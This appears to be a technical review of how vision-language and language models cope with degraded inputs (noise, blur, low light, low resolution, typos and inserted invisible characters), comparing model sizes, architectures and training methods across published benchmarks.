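No published study appears to compare the GPT, Claude or Gemini models released later in 2026 with their predecessors on noisy, dark or low-contrast images. Some tests of corrupted images include only one model from each developer. *Losing the Plot* (2025), for example, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on damaged charts. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to about 50% under severe blur, but the paper tested no other Claude model, so this result doesn't show whether newer Claude models handle blur better than older ones.

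Dark scenes are a similar gap. In *DarkQA* (2025), which simulates low light in indoor scenes, GPT-4o was the most accurate model, but its accuracy still dropped as the light fell. In *SynDORBench* (2026), many models reached an F1 score of 0.8 by day, but none did at night (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). GPT-4o's results would be a natural baseline for testing its successors.

### Gains on ordinary images

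Developers have reported much larger gains on clean images. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) lists perceiving images among the model's improvements. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 88.7% on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and from 64.2% to 86.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model understands what is on a computer screen. Errors therefore fell by 43% on the charts and 62% on the screens.

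OpenAI reported a similar gain for GPT-6.2, which scored 71.7% on image understanding, up from 47.4% for GPT-6. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major GPT-6.2 upgrade* attributes both figures to OpenAI's internal testing. The version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is based on GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two GPT-6.2 models. If the GPT-6 model in the comparison belonged to a different tier, the gain reflects the change in tier as well as generation.

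Independent trials also found improvement, with reservations. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* tested models on image problems that had defeated the leading models of 2025. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 solved many of them consistently, but Google's Gemini models did not. The article judged the progress modest and compared the two better models' geometric reasoning to that of young children. TechRadar's *ChatGPT claims it's much better at understanding photos now* describes a journalist testing GPT-6.2 on six visual tasks with ordinary photos. None of these reports describes a test with added noise, dim light or reduced contrast.

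A newer model with a large enough gain on clean images will probably also do better on degraded ones. If GPT-6.2's accuracy on clean images is 71.7% and GPT-6's is 47.4%, GPT-6.2 stays ahead on degraded images unless the share of its accuracy that it keeps is less than about 66% (47.4/71.7) of the share GPT-6 keeps. For example, if GPT-6 kept 90% of its accuracy on a set of noisy images, GPT-6.2 would fall behind only if it kept less than about 60%.

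None of the newer models in this section lost nearly that much. In the Qwen, Molmo, LLaVA and GPT pairs with both clean and degraded scores, the newer model's retention was always at least 90% of the older one's. GPT-6.2 will therefore probably read more degraded images correctly than GPT-6, if OpenAI's internal test resembles those images.

A newer model's lead on clean images is easier to lose on degraded images when the lead is small. LLaVA-OneVision scored 5.5 points higher than LLaVA-1.5 on clean images. To stay ahead on degraded images, it had to keep a share of its clean score that was more than 94% as large as the share LLaVA-1.5 kept. Its share was 93% as large, so the older model scored higher.

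## Why added size or a new release may not help with degraded images

LLaVA-OneVision lost its lead over the older LLaVA-1.5 under strong noise, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had a larger average drop than the 4-billion-parameter version. Researchers have proposed explanations for results like these based on the vision encoder, the kind of detail that damage removes, the resolution a model works at, the projection layer and the training. More than one can be true, and some have much better evidence than others.

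### Most added parameters go to the language model

As in Qianfan-VL, most of the extra parameters in larger InternVL models go to the language model. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, give the parameter counts for each part of their models, in billions:

| Model | Vision encoder | Language model | Encoder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 27% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.3 | 4.4 | 6% |
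| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.3 | 14.8 | 2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5.5 | 32.8 | 14% |
| InternVL3.5-241B-A28B | 5.5 | 235.1 | 2% |

The Qwen3-VL encoder grows at a smaller model size, but by less. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists a 300-million-parameter encoder for the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models and a 400-million-parameter encoder for all larger models, up to 235 billion. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports that both sizes of Molmo2 use the same encoder design and that all three sizes of Gemma 3 use an identical encoder.

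In the Qwen and InternVL families, two models with the same encoder design can have different encoder weights, because the developers trained the encoder together with the language model.

The three InternVL models in Saxena and colleagues' benchmark all use the same 300-million-parameter encoder, so comparing them shows roughly what a larger language model adds. The average drop in scores was slightly smaller for the larger models, but mild shot noise lowered all three models' scores by about the same amount.

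Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, looked inside the models more directly. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to name the object in a photo from the vectors at one point in the model. If a probe succeeds, the information is present at that point, whether or not the model goes on to use it. On clean photos of dog breeds, they compared LLaVA-NeXT models with three sizes of language model:

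| Language model | Probe on the encoder's output | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 90.4% | 31.0% |
| 13 billion | 90.5% | 36.9% |
| 34 billion | 91.0% | 49.4% |

The larger language models made much better use of nearly the same visual information. This suggests that a larger language model can help with a faded digit only if the encoder has captured it. However, Chandhok and colleagues did not repeat the size comparison with degraded images.

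A larger encoder doesn't guarantee better performance either. *On the Limits of Scale* examines 375 cases of inverse scaling, in which a larger model does worse than a smaller one. In 50 of them, all from the InternVL family, the larger model also had an encoder about twenty times as large. In another 271, the two models had the same type of encoder, but this doesn't show that a shared encoder causes the problem, because the count may reflect how many of the compared models share one.

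### Fine detail disappears first

Another explanation involves spatial frequency, the fineness of a pattern. Large shapes, such as a receipt's outline, have low spatial frequencies, and the thin strokes of its print have high ones. Corruptions affect these frequencies differently.

Reducing contrast weakens every frequency by the same factor, while Gaussian blur mostly removes high frequencies. If the blur has a standard deviation of s pixels, a pattern with f cycles per pixel keeps this share of its contrast:

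e^(−2π²s²f²)

A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels leaves strokes that repeat every 6 pixels with 11% of their contrast, while a pattern that repeats every 30 pixels keeps 92%. Gaussian noise also harms fine detail most, as Miller and colleagues argued for image classifiers. Glass blur breaks up thin strokes and leaves the overall brightness almost unchanged.

If this explanation is right, models should tolerate changes in tone better than blurred or displaced pixels, especially when they have to read. In the pilot study for OCR-Robust, pixelation did far more harm than reduced contrast, which fits this prediction.

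*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues, 2026) compares results across tasks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, tested on four groups of corruptions modelled on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Test | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (text in photos) | 81.8 | 34.1 | 33.9 | 70.9 | 58.9 |
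| OCRBench (reading text) | 82.3 | 31.7 | 19.9 | 68.6 | 47.0 |
| VQAv2 (general questions about photos) | 82.2 | 58.8 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 |

Scores on clean images were almost equal across the three tests. Noise and blur lowered the two reading scores by 48 to 62 points, but the general score by only 17 to 23. Weather effects, which mostly change tone or hide parts of the picture, lowered all three scores by 9 to 14 points.

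This fits the frequency explanation but doesn't prove it, because the highest severity of blur may be harsher than the highest severity of fog. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues ran better-controlled tests that altered one spatial frequency at a time, but these covered only two models and did not involve reading.

The frequency explanation also suggests why a better model might have a larger drop in performance. A model that has learned to read small print depends on high frequencies, which noise and blur remove first, so it can lose correct answers that a weaker model would have missed even on clean images.

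### Models built for sharper images

Developers often raise the resolution at which a model works. This helps the model read small print in a sharp photo, but it may not help with a photo that had little detail to begin with.

Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested 66 versions of CLIP and similar models on 15 sets of images in *LR0.FM*. They shrank each image to as little as 16 × 16 pixels, then enlarged it to the size the model expects. Models built for larger inputs, such as 336 × 336 pixels, generally retained less of their accuracy than versions built for 224 × 224. Pathak and colleagues suggest that the extra enlargement causes this. With patches 14 pixels on a side, each patch in the 224-pixel version covers one pixel of a 16 × 16 image. In the 336-pixel version, each patch covers less than half a pixel, so neighbouring patches mostly repeat one another.

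The same study found that larger models were on average more robust to low resolution, which is evidence against a general claim that size doesn't help. The quality of the training data mattered more than its quantity. Models trained on the DataComp-1B dataset generally did better than those trained on LAION-2B, even though LAION-2B has over 500 million more image-text pairs.

Pathak and colleagues also corrected a flaw in retention, which can reward a model that was guessing all along. One model scored 2.7% on clean pictures of 100 aircraft types and 1% on tiny ones, which is what guessing would give. Its retention was still 37%. They therefore multiply retention by

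1 − e^(−200E²)

where E is clean accuracy minus the accuracy expected from guessing. Here E is 0.017, and the corrected score is about 2%.

Those experiments used image classification. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight vision-language models on 1,200 questions, with each image at 12 sizes from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side. The table shows accuracy in percent at three of those sizes for seven of the models.

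| Model | Large images | 112 px | 336 px | 1,344 px | Drop from 1,344 to 112 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | native size | 36.2 | 50.4 | 59.9 | 23.7 |
| Kimi-VL | native size | 36.9 | 46.9 | 57.3 | 20.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | tiles | 36.3 | 47.2 | 58.5 | 22.2 |
| InternVL2.5 | tiles | 40.3 | 49.8 | 55.6 | 15.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | tiles | 42.0 | 50.5 | 53.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | commercial model | 42.3 | 49.8 | 56.7 | 14.4 |
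| Gemini 1.5 Pro | commercial model | 42.0 | 51.7 | 59.5 | 17.5 |

Qwen2.5-VL beat LLaVA-OneVision by 6 points on the largest images, tied with it at about 336 pixels, and lost to it by 6 points on the smallest. Li and colleagues conclude that models working at an image's native size reach higher peak scores but are less robust, while models that use tiles are steadier. MiniCPM-o is an exception, since it uses tiles but its score dropped almost as much as Qwen2.5-VL's. Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well as the best model on both the largest and smallest images, so a model can do well on large images without doing poorly on small ones.

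Their measure of instability also exaggerates the problem because it adds up every change in accuracy from one image size to the next, gains as well as drops. MiniCPM-o's accuracy never fell as the images got larger, yet it scored 0.222, worse than LLaVA-OneVision's 0.159. Most of Qwen's 0.299 likewise comes from its improvement with sharper images.

The effect of resolution depended heavily on the task. In Li and colleagues' fitted trend lines, each extra 100 pixels added 3.7 points on questions that required reading text, but only 0.2 on questions about a picture's general content.

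A difference in working resolution may also explain why, in Parikh and colleagues' figures, the older LLaVA-1.5 often did better under noise than the newer Qwen2.5-VL. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, but LLaVA-1.5's encoder receives images at 336 × 336 pixels, while Qwen2.5-VL works at the image's own size.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5: clean | Noise | Blur | Qwen2.5-VL: clean | Noise | Blur |
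|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object present?) | 87.0 | 80.7 | 77.8 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| GQA (objects and their relations) | 61.9 | 57.4 | 56.4 | 60.2 | 47.3 | 51.1 |
| VQAv2 | 76.7 | 69.4 | 67.8 | 82.2 | 58.8 | 65.7 |
| TextVQA | 46.1 | 35.0 | 24.8 | 81.8 | 34.1 | 33.9 |

POPE is the most useful comparison because the two models' clean scores are almost equal. Noise lowered the newer model's score by 14.3 points and the older one's by 6.3. Ngnawé and colleagues found a similar gap between these models with strong Gaussian noise.

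One possible reason is that shrinking a photo to 336 pixels averages out some of the noise. It also discards fine detail that blur would have removed anyway. Parikh and colleagues did not test this. A simple check would be to shrink the noisy photos before giving them to Qwen.

Erol suggested the opposite for blur, that encoders with a fixed input size might lose fine detail more easily than those that adapt to the image. The POPE and GQA results don't support this, although the models also differ in training and design.

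### The projection layer

If the projection layer, which links the encoder to the language model, handled degraded images badly, neither a better encoder nor a larger language model would fully solve the problem.

Chandhok and colleagues looked for such a weakness by adding noise, blur and snow to photographs of common objects. They measured the average drop, in percentage points, at three places in each model, using probes for the first two.

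| Model | After the encoder | After the projection layer | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | −0.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7.6 | 8.4 | 6.8 |

They conclude that the projection layer is the least robust part, especially in the two LLaVA models. The evidence for this is weak, because the drop was only 0.5 points larger after the projection layer than after the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, and 0.8 points larger in LLaVA-NeXT. Most of the loss had already appeared in the encoder's output.

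The BLIP models' advantage over the LLaVA models was already there after the encoder, and BLIP-2's projection layer added 0.8 points to the drop, the same as LLaVA-NeXT's. But Chandhok and colleagues attribute the difference to the projection layers. LLaVA uses a small, simple network, while the BLIP models use a more elaborate one that selects information from the image.

The accuracy of the models' own answers fell less, but that doesn't mean the language model repaired the damage. Only 38% of BLIP-2's answers on the clean photos were correct, although a probe could identify 98% of the objects from its encoder's output. Losing some visual information makes little difference to a model that fails to use most of it.

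In these results, the newer LLaVA-NeXT also lost its lead over LLaVA-1.5 when photos were degraded. Its answers were 94.1% correct on clean photos, compared with 90.2% for LLaVA-1.5, but on degraded photos the two models scored 87.3% and 87.4%, respectively.

### Changing the training but not the size

Training could explain why models of the same size differ so much. JPEG compression barely affected the InternVL models in *VLM-RobustBench*, possibly because InternVL3.5's developers randomly applied it to images during training. But it barely affected the Qwen models either, so it may just be easy for models to handle. To find out what effect training has, researchers need to compare models that differ only in how they were trained.

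Li and colleagues further trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on images at mixed resolutions. Its average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.8% and varied slightly less across image sizes. On reading text, its accuracy stayed at 54.0% and varied more. They report no comparison model with the same extra training at a single resolution, so the gain may come from the extra training rather than the mixed resolutions.

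Pathak and colleagues left their models' original weights unchanged and trained small sets of extra values to add to the patch vectors at each layer, because low resolution changed the vectors in the early layers most. In one CLIP-like model, the extra values increased the parameter count by about 1%. They raised accuracy on 16 × 16 images from 23.4% to 30.2% but lowered it on full-size images from 69.4% to 67.9%.

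Parikh and colleagues ran the most informative experiment, because they trained matched pairs of models. One model in each pair had ordinary training. The other had latent denoising, which works in four steps:

1. The encoder and projection layer turn a clean image into visual tokens.
2. The training program damages about 12% of those tokens. It blanks out some and mixes random noise into the rest. A token z becomes (1 − τ)z + τε, where ε is the noise and τ is a random strength of up to 0.15.
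3. The language model processes the damaged tokens. From a layer halfway through it, a small extra network tries to reconstruct the encoder's original vectors.
4. Training rewards accurate reconstruction as well as correct answers to questions.

The researchers remove the extra network after training, so the model's size and speed stay the same. The training damages only the tokens, so the better results on noisy photographs don't come from training on them.

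On MMStar, a test of general visual understanding, the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 fell from 33.7% to 29.5% under the strongest noise, a drop of 4.2 points. The model trained with latent denoising fell from 36.8% to 35.3%, a drop of 1.5. The denoising-trained model scored higher on noisy images than the ordinary model did on clean ones. Of its 5.8-point lead under noise, 3.1 points already existed on clean images and 2.7 came from the smaller drop.

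The benefit was less impressive elsewhere. The next table gives drops in percentage points, with ordinary training first and latent denoising second.

| Model and test | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, MMStar | 4.2 → 1.5 | 2.9 → 0.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | 11.1 → 10.2 | 21.3 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MMStar | 16.5 → 14.9 | 19.3 → 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | 47.7 → 47.2 | 47.9 → 47.8 |

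The method hardly changed how much noise and blur reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at reading text. It raised TextVQA accuracy by about 2 points on clean, noisy and blurred images alike. This would help someone with a grainy receipt a little, but mainly because the model reads better in general.

The matched pairs show that robustness can rise without added size. The two LLaVA models have the same encoder, number of parameters and training questions, so the training method or chance must explain why one lost 4.2 points and the other 1.5. The results tables include no margins of error, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall improvement because the method raised accuracy on all 11 tests under all four groups of corruptions, for both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL.

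The experiment leaves open whether size also helps, because each pair compares models of the same size. Suppose a LLaVA model twice as large lost 3 points with ordinary training and 1 point with latent denoising. Size and training would then both help, but the results for the smaller pair would be unchanged. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train several sizes of one model both ways and test them all on the same degraded images.

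## Typing errors and scrambled text in language models

Extra parameters are more likely to help with noisy text than with noisy images. Larger vision-language models often have the same vision encoder as smaller ones, and a bigger language model can't recover detail the encoder missed. Typed text reaches the language model without an encoder. If a question contains "reciept", all the letters of "receipt" are still there, and the whole model can help recover the word.

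Larger language models usually keep a greater share of their accuracy when a question contains typing errors. They also lose fewer percentage points on some tests, but not on others.

### What one misspelling does to the tokens

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, asked models to name the word that fits a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan" for "cygnet". In their example, the tokenizer treats "young" as one token but splits the misspelling "youneg" into "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to age. To answer "cygnet", the model has to combine the two pieces, ignore the extra letter and produce roughly the vector it would have produced for "young". The word "swan" helps by limiting what the misspelled word could be.

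A misspelling therefore gives the model smaller tokens than usual as well as wrong letters. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the smaller tokens alone. It gave models the problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, with every character as a separate token and no letters changed. The table shows accuracy in percent.

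| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character | Drop (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 | 34.9 | 41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 | 26.7 | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9 | 86.4 | 4.5 | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 | 6.4 | 93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6 | 91.5 | 3.1 | 97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 94.1 | 91.4 | 2.7 | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 | 2.6 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82.8 | 69.6 | 13.2 | 84% |
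| Llama 3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 94% |

The two smallest Qwen models depend heavily on familiar tokens, while those with 4 billion parameters or more can mostly do without them. Model family also matters, since Llama 3.1-70B lost slightly more performance than Qwen3-4B, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters.

Misleading tokens reduce accuracy more than small ones do. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter "A" after every character, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B fell to 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two As. The tokenizer had merged many of the single As with neighbouring characters into tokens unrelated to the original words. When the researchers forced the tokenizer to keep every character separate, one A did less harm than two, as expected. "Youneg" is a mild case of the same problem, because "you" is a real word that misleads the model.

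Two other studies also suggest that damage inside words is the main difficulty. In *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024), models generally handled reordered tokens better than reordered or altered characters. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared typing errors with filler, which makes a question longer but leaves its words intact. Filler lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K only from 84.5% to 84.0%, while keyboard errors lowered it to 70.6%.

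### Model size in the multilingual study

Zhao and colleagues made the broadest comparison by size, testing three sizes in each of three model families on five tasks in up to 12 languages. The next table gives their average scores at a 10% error rate for instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. Relative loss is the share of the clean score that a model loses, or 100% minus retention. The clean scores and drops are calculated from the other two columns.

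| Model | Clean | With errors | Drop (points) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 23.8 | 21.5 | 2.4 | 9.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.4 | 48.5 | 2.9 | 5.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.4 | 59.1 | 2.3 | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 18.0 | 16.3 | 1.7 | 9.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 31.7 | 29.2 | 2.5 | 7.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 38.5 | 36.8 | 1.7 | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5 | 27.9 | 1.7 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.5 | 44.5 | 4.0 | 8.2% |
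| Qwen3 8B | 50.0 | 47.2 | 2.9 | 5.7% |

In the Gemma and OLMo families, relative loss shrinks with every increase in size. In the Qwen family, the smallest and largest models tie and the middle one does worst. The paper's statements are similarly mixed, with a warning in the introduction that size doesn't guarantee robustness and a conclusion in the results section that larger models are more robust.

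Size appears to help less when the drop is measured in points. Gemma's largest model lost about as many points as its smallest, and Qwen's largest lost more than its smallest. In Gemma and OLMo, the relative loss shrank with size because clean scores rose while the number of points lost stayed about level.

Relative loss is probably the fairer measure here, and it may understate the benefit of size. Three of the five tasks are multiple-choice, so guessing alone earns points. If all five tasks count equally in the average, guessing would score about 17. In that case, Gemma 3 1B started only about 7 points above guessing and lost a third of that margin, while the 12-billion-parameter model lost about a twentieth of its margin. OLMo 2 1B scored barely above guessing even before errors were added, so its results are weak evidence of how it handles them.

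Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not seem to improve robustness. On MGSM, a multilingual set of maths problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48 to 33 when the error rate in the text was 40%. Across model families and tasks, the tuned models often lost at least as many points as the untuned versions. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't narrow the gap in scores between clean and damaged questions.

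Zhao and colleagues also tested the Qwen3 models on harder problems, giving them 60 competition problems from AIME 2025 and 2026 in each of five languages. The larger models were again more robust than the smaller ones, but all sizes still got worse at high error rates, especially in Russian and Bengali.

Larger models may handle misspellings better than smaller ones without handling unusual phrasing any better. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) rewrote GSM8K problems in the English of second-language speakers, and separately added typing errors. At the highest error rate, typing errors lowered the strongest models' scores by only 5 to 7 points and the weaker models' scores by 18 to 19. The second-language phrasing lowered every model's score by about 19 to 22 points.

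### Errors in questions a model had already answered

A model that knows more starts with a higher score, which complicates every comparison so far. Tsuji and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each model only definitions it had already matched to the right word, so every model started at 100%. They then inserted a random letter or digit into 1 to 16 of the tokens that mattered most for the answer. With two errors, "a young swan" might become "a youneg s5wan".

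Among ten models tested from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the larger ones kept more of their accuracy, even with many errors in the input. A single error lowered Gemma 2's accuracy to 86% at 2 billion parameters, 93% at 9 billion and 95% at 27 billion. Because these models started from equal scores, the larger ones lost less accuracy both in percentage points and as a share of their starting score.

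However, the test was easier for the larger models in two ways. First, the researchers placed the errors by finding the tokens that mattered most to the smallest model with the same tokenizer, so the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model faced errors chosen for the 2-billion-parameter one. Second, they tested each model on the 5,000 definitions (1,000 for the Llama models) that it had answered most confidently, out of more than 62,000. A larger model probably knows more of those words, so its most confident 5,000 are further from the limits of its knowledge. The researchers made the sets overlap as much as possible for models with the same tokenizer, which reduces this second problem but may not remove it.

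They also looked inside the models for neurons, the individual units in each layer, that respond to errors. For each neuron, they calculated:

Score = activity on text with an error − the larger of (activity on clean text, activity on split text)

Split text is correctly spelled but cut into as many tokens as the misspelled version, for example "y" and "oung". Subtracting it removes neurons that respond only to a word being split. The researchers called the top 0.5% of neurons on this score "typo neurons".

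In Gemma 2, many of these neurons were in the early layers, where other research suggests that models assemble tokens into words. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had many in the last layers instead. All three families also had many in the middle layers, which draw on the rest of the sentence. To check whether the neurons mattered, Tsuji and colleagues set their output to zero in the Gemma models, and did the same to an equal number of random neurons:

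| Model | One error, nothing switched off | One error, random neurons off | One error, typo neurons off | No error, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 87% | 73% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 96% | 90% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 94% | 91% | 96% |

Switching off the typo neurons lowered performance more than switching off random ones, so they do contribute. But in the smallest model, switching them off lowered the score by 16 points on correctly spelled definitions and 13 points on misspelled ones. These neurons seem to process words and grammar in general, which also repairs errors, and the paper gives the same interpretation. If so, a model that improves at reading ordinary text should also improve somewhat at reading misspelled text, which would help explain why model size affects robustness to typos.

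The results for attention heads, the components that let one token draw on others, are weaker. The heads that responded most to errors spread their attention over the whole sentence instead of concentrating on the damaged word. In the smallest Gemma model, switching these heads off did more harm than switching off random heads, but in the other two models the reverse was true.

### Errors copied from Wikipedia

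Real typing errors don't always look like random ones. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, collected misspellings that Wikipedia editors had later corrected, and inserted them into test questions in six languages. They trained nine models on three tasks and then measured how many points each model lost on average:

- mT5, in five sizes: 2.27 points for the largest (13 billion parameters), and 2.47 to 2.95 for the others
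- XLM-R, with 279 million parameters: 3.29
- mBERT, with 179 million: 3.58
- Falcon, with 7 billion: 3.67
- BLOOM, with 7 billion: 4.27

Falcon and BLOOM did worse than XLM-R and mBERT, which are about 25 to 40 times smaller, and worse than every mT5 model, including one with 300 million parameters. Size is therefore a poor predictor of robustness across models with different designs.

Within the mT5 family, the averages don't follow size neatly, because the smallest model had the second-smallest drop. The pattern is clearer on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, on which guessing would give 33%:

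| Model | Clean | With errors | Drop (points) | Share lost of the score above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5-300M | 69.1 | 64.6 | 4.5 | 13% |
| mT5-580M | 79.5 | 73.6 | 5.9 | 13% |
| mT5-1B | 83.8 | 78.3 | 5.5 | 11% |
| mT5-3B | 86.0 | 80.9 | 5.1 | 10% |
| mT5-13B | 87.3 | 82.9 | 4.4 | 8% |

The smallest and largest models look equally robust when measured by the drop in score. The last column, calculated from the others, shows that the smallest model lost few points mainly because it started with a lower score.

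Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness of Falcon and BLOOM. The first is training data. mT5 was trained on nearly four times as much English text as Falcon and 24 times as much as BLOOM, so its data probably contained more misspellings. This can't fully explain the weakness, since XLM-R and mBERT were trained on far less text than either and still did better. The second is the training method. Falcon and BLOOM were trained to predict the next token from the text before it, while the other models were trained to fill in blanked-out words, which may suit some tasks better.

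On named entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, places and organisations, BLOOM lost 8.3 points and Falcon 4.7, compared with 1.9 for mT5-13B, the largest mT5. The errors in this task came from a program that imitates keyboard slips, because Wikipedia's corrections contain few names. On natural language inference, where the errors came from Wikipedia, the gap between the models was much smaller. Falcon lost 5.7 points and mT5-13B 4.4 in the languages they share, while BLOOM lost 5.4 and mT5-13B 4.6 in the languages those two share.

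The mT5 models were also poor at finding names in clean text. The largest scored 45, compared with 90 for mBERT, and both lost about 4% of their clean score on noisy text. BLOOM's next-token design is a plausible explanation for its 14% loss, but nobody tested this by training two models that differed only in design. It would not explain differences among Gemma, Qwen and Llama, which all predict the next token too.

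Training on misspelled text reduced how much BLOOM's score on names dropped when the text contained errors, but partly by lowering its score on clean text. In English, the drop shrank from 6.1 points to 3.4, but only half a point of that change came from a higher score on misspelled text. The benefit was greater in Spanish, where the score on misspelled text rose by 2.7 points and the score on clean text fell by 2.0.

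Results with Wikipedia errors and keyboard errors are not interchangeable. Zhao and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B the same MGSM problems with three kinds of error at a 70% rate. It scored 38.8 with errors based on keyboard layouts, 16.4 with Wikipedia errors and 12.0 with errors that ignored the layout. Some of the Wikipedia edits change the meaning of the question by replacing one word with another.

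The two studies also differ on English, which was among the most robust languages in the multilingual study but usually the least robust in the one that used Wikipedia errors. One likely cause is that the English test set had almost twice as many damaged verbs as the Spanish, German or French ones.

### Extra characters and longer thinking

Models that perform similarly on text with mild errors differ more when the damage is heavier. Zhuo and colleagues inserted one to three invisible characters after every character of a GSM8K problem. A person sees nothing unusual, but a model receives "the" as at least six tokens, half of them noise. The researchers designed this to stop people from copying exam questions into a chatbot, but they didn't tailor it to any particular model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

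| Model | Clean | 1 inserted | 2 inserted | 3 inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |

The larger Qwen model did much better than the smaller one on noisy text, and thinking usually helped both. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons at length before answering, still solved 71% of the problems when the text had three noise characters for every real one. All six models scored between 94% and 97% on clean text, so their clean scores didn't reveal these differences.

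Thinking can do more for noisy text than it did for blurred images, where it could not recover the lost detail, because every original letter is still in the input and the model only has to separate the letters from the noise. The models often wrote out this step in their answers. Without thinking mode, Qwen3-30B wrote out a cleaned-up version of the problem in about two-thirds of its answers. It got about half of those problems right, compared with a third of the problems it answered without rewriting.

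Better prompts also raised accuracy. When the researchers told Qwen3-30B to remove the meaningless characters before answering, its accuracy with one inserted character rose from 43.4% to 66.0%, about the same as the 235-billion-parameter model without that instruction. A worked example raised it to 78.8%. Llama 3.1-70B went from 10.0% to 16.2% with the instruction and to 50.8% with the example. Someone who regularly pastes in garbled text could try adding this instruction before paying for a larger model.

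Thinking was less clearly an advantage on 100 programming contest problems. It raised all three models' scores on problems with one inserted character. But it raised DeepSeek's and Qwen3-235B's scores on clean problems proportionally more, so the inserted character cost those two models a larger share of their clean scores. With thinking, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 37.9 to 55.7 on clean problems but only from 18.9 to 23.0 on damaged ones.

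Accuracy depends on the length of the text as well as the density of the noise. Adding a long, irrelevant introduction hardly affected Qwen3-30B on clean problems. With one invisible character after every letter, the same introduction lowered the model's accuracy with thinking turned off from 43.4% to 5.2%. A model that handles a short garbled message may therefore fail on a long garbled document.

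### Older and newer models

GPT-3.5-Turbo already tolerated light typing errors fairly well in 2023. *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust* (2023) reports that these errors lowered the model's GSM8K accuracy by 3.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the prompting method. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it by 9.7 to 12.2 points, possibly because the synonyms produced phrases that are rare in training text.

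*Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) tested models on text whose letters were scrambled so thoroughly that its tokens changed almost completely. The models had to restore the original text or answer questions using only the scrambled version, and the paper reported that GPT-4 handled the scrambled text almost perfectly. This test was different from the one for GPT-3.5-Turbo and harsher, so the two results don't measure how much one generation improved on the other.

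In a more direct comparison, Zhuo and colleagues inserted invisible characters into the input and found that Qwen3 was generally more robust than its predecessor, Qwen2.5, while the Llama 3 models could hardly answer. Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode improves its robustness further, without any change in model size.

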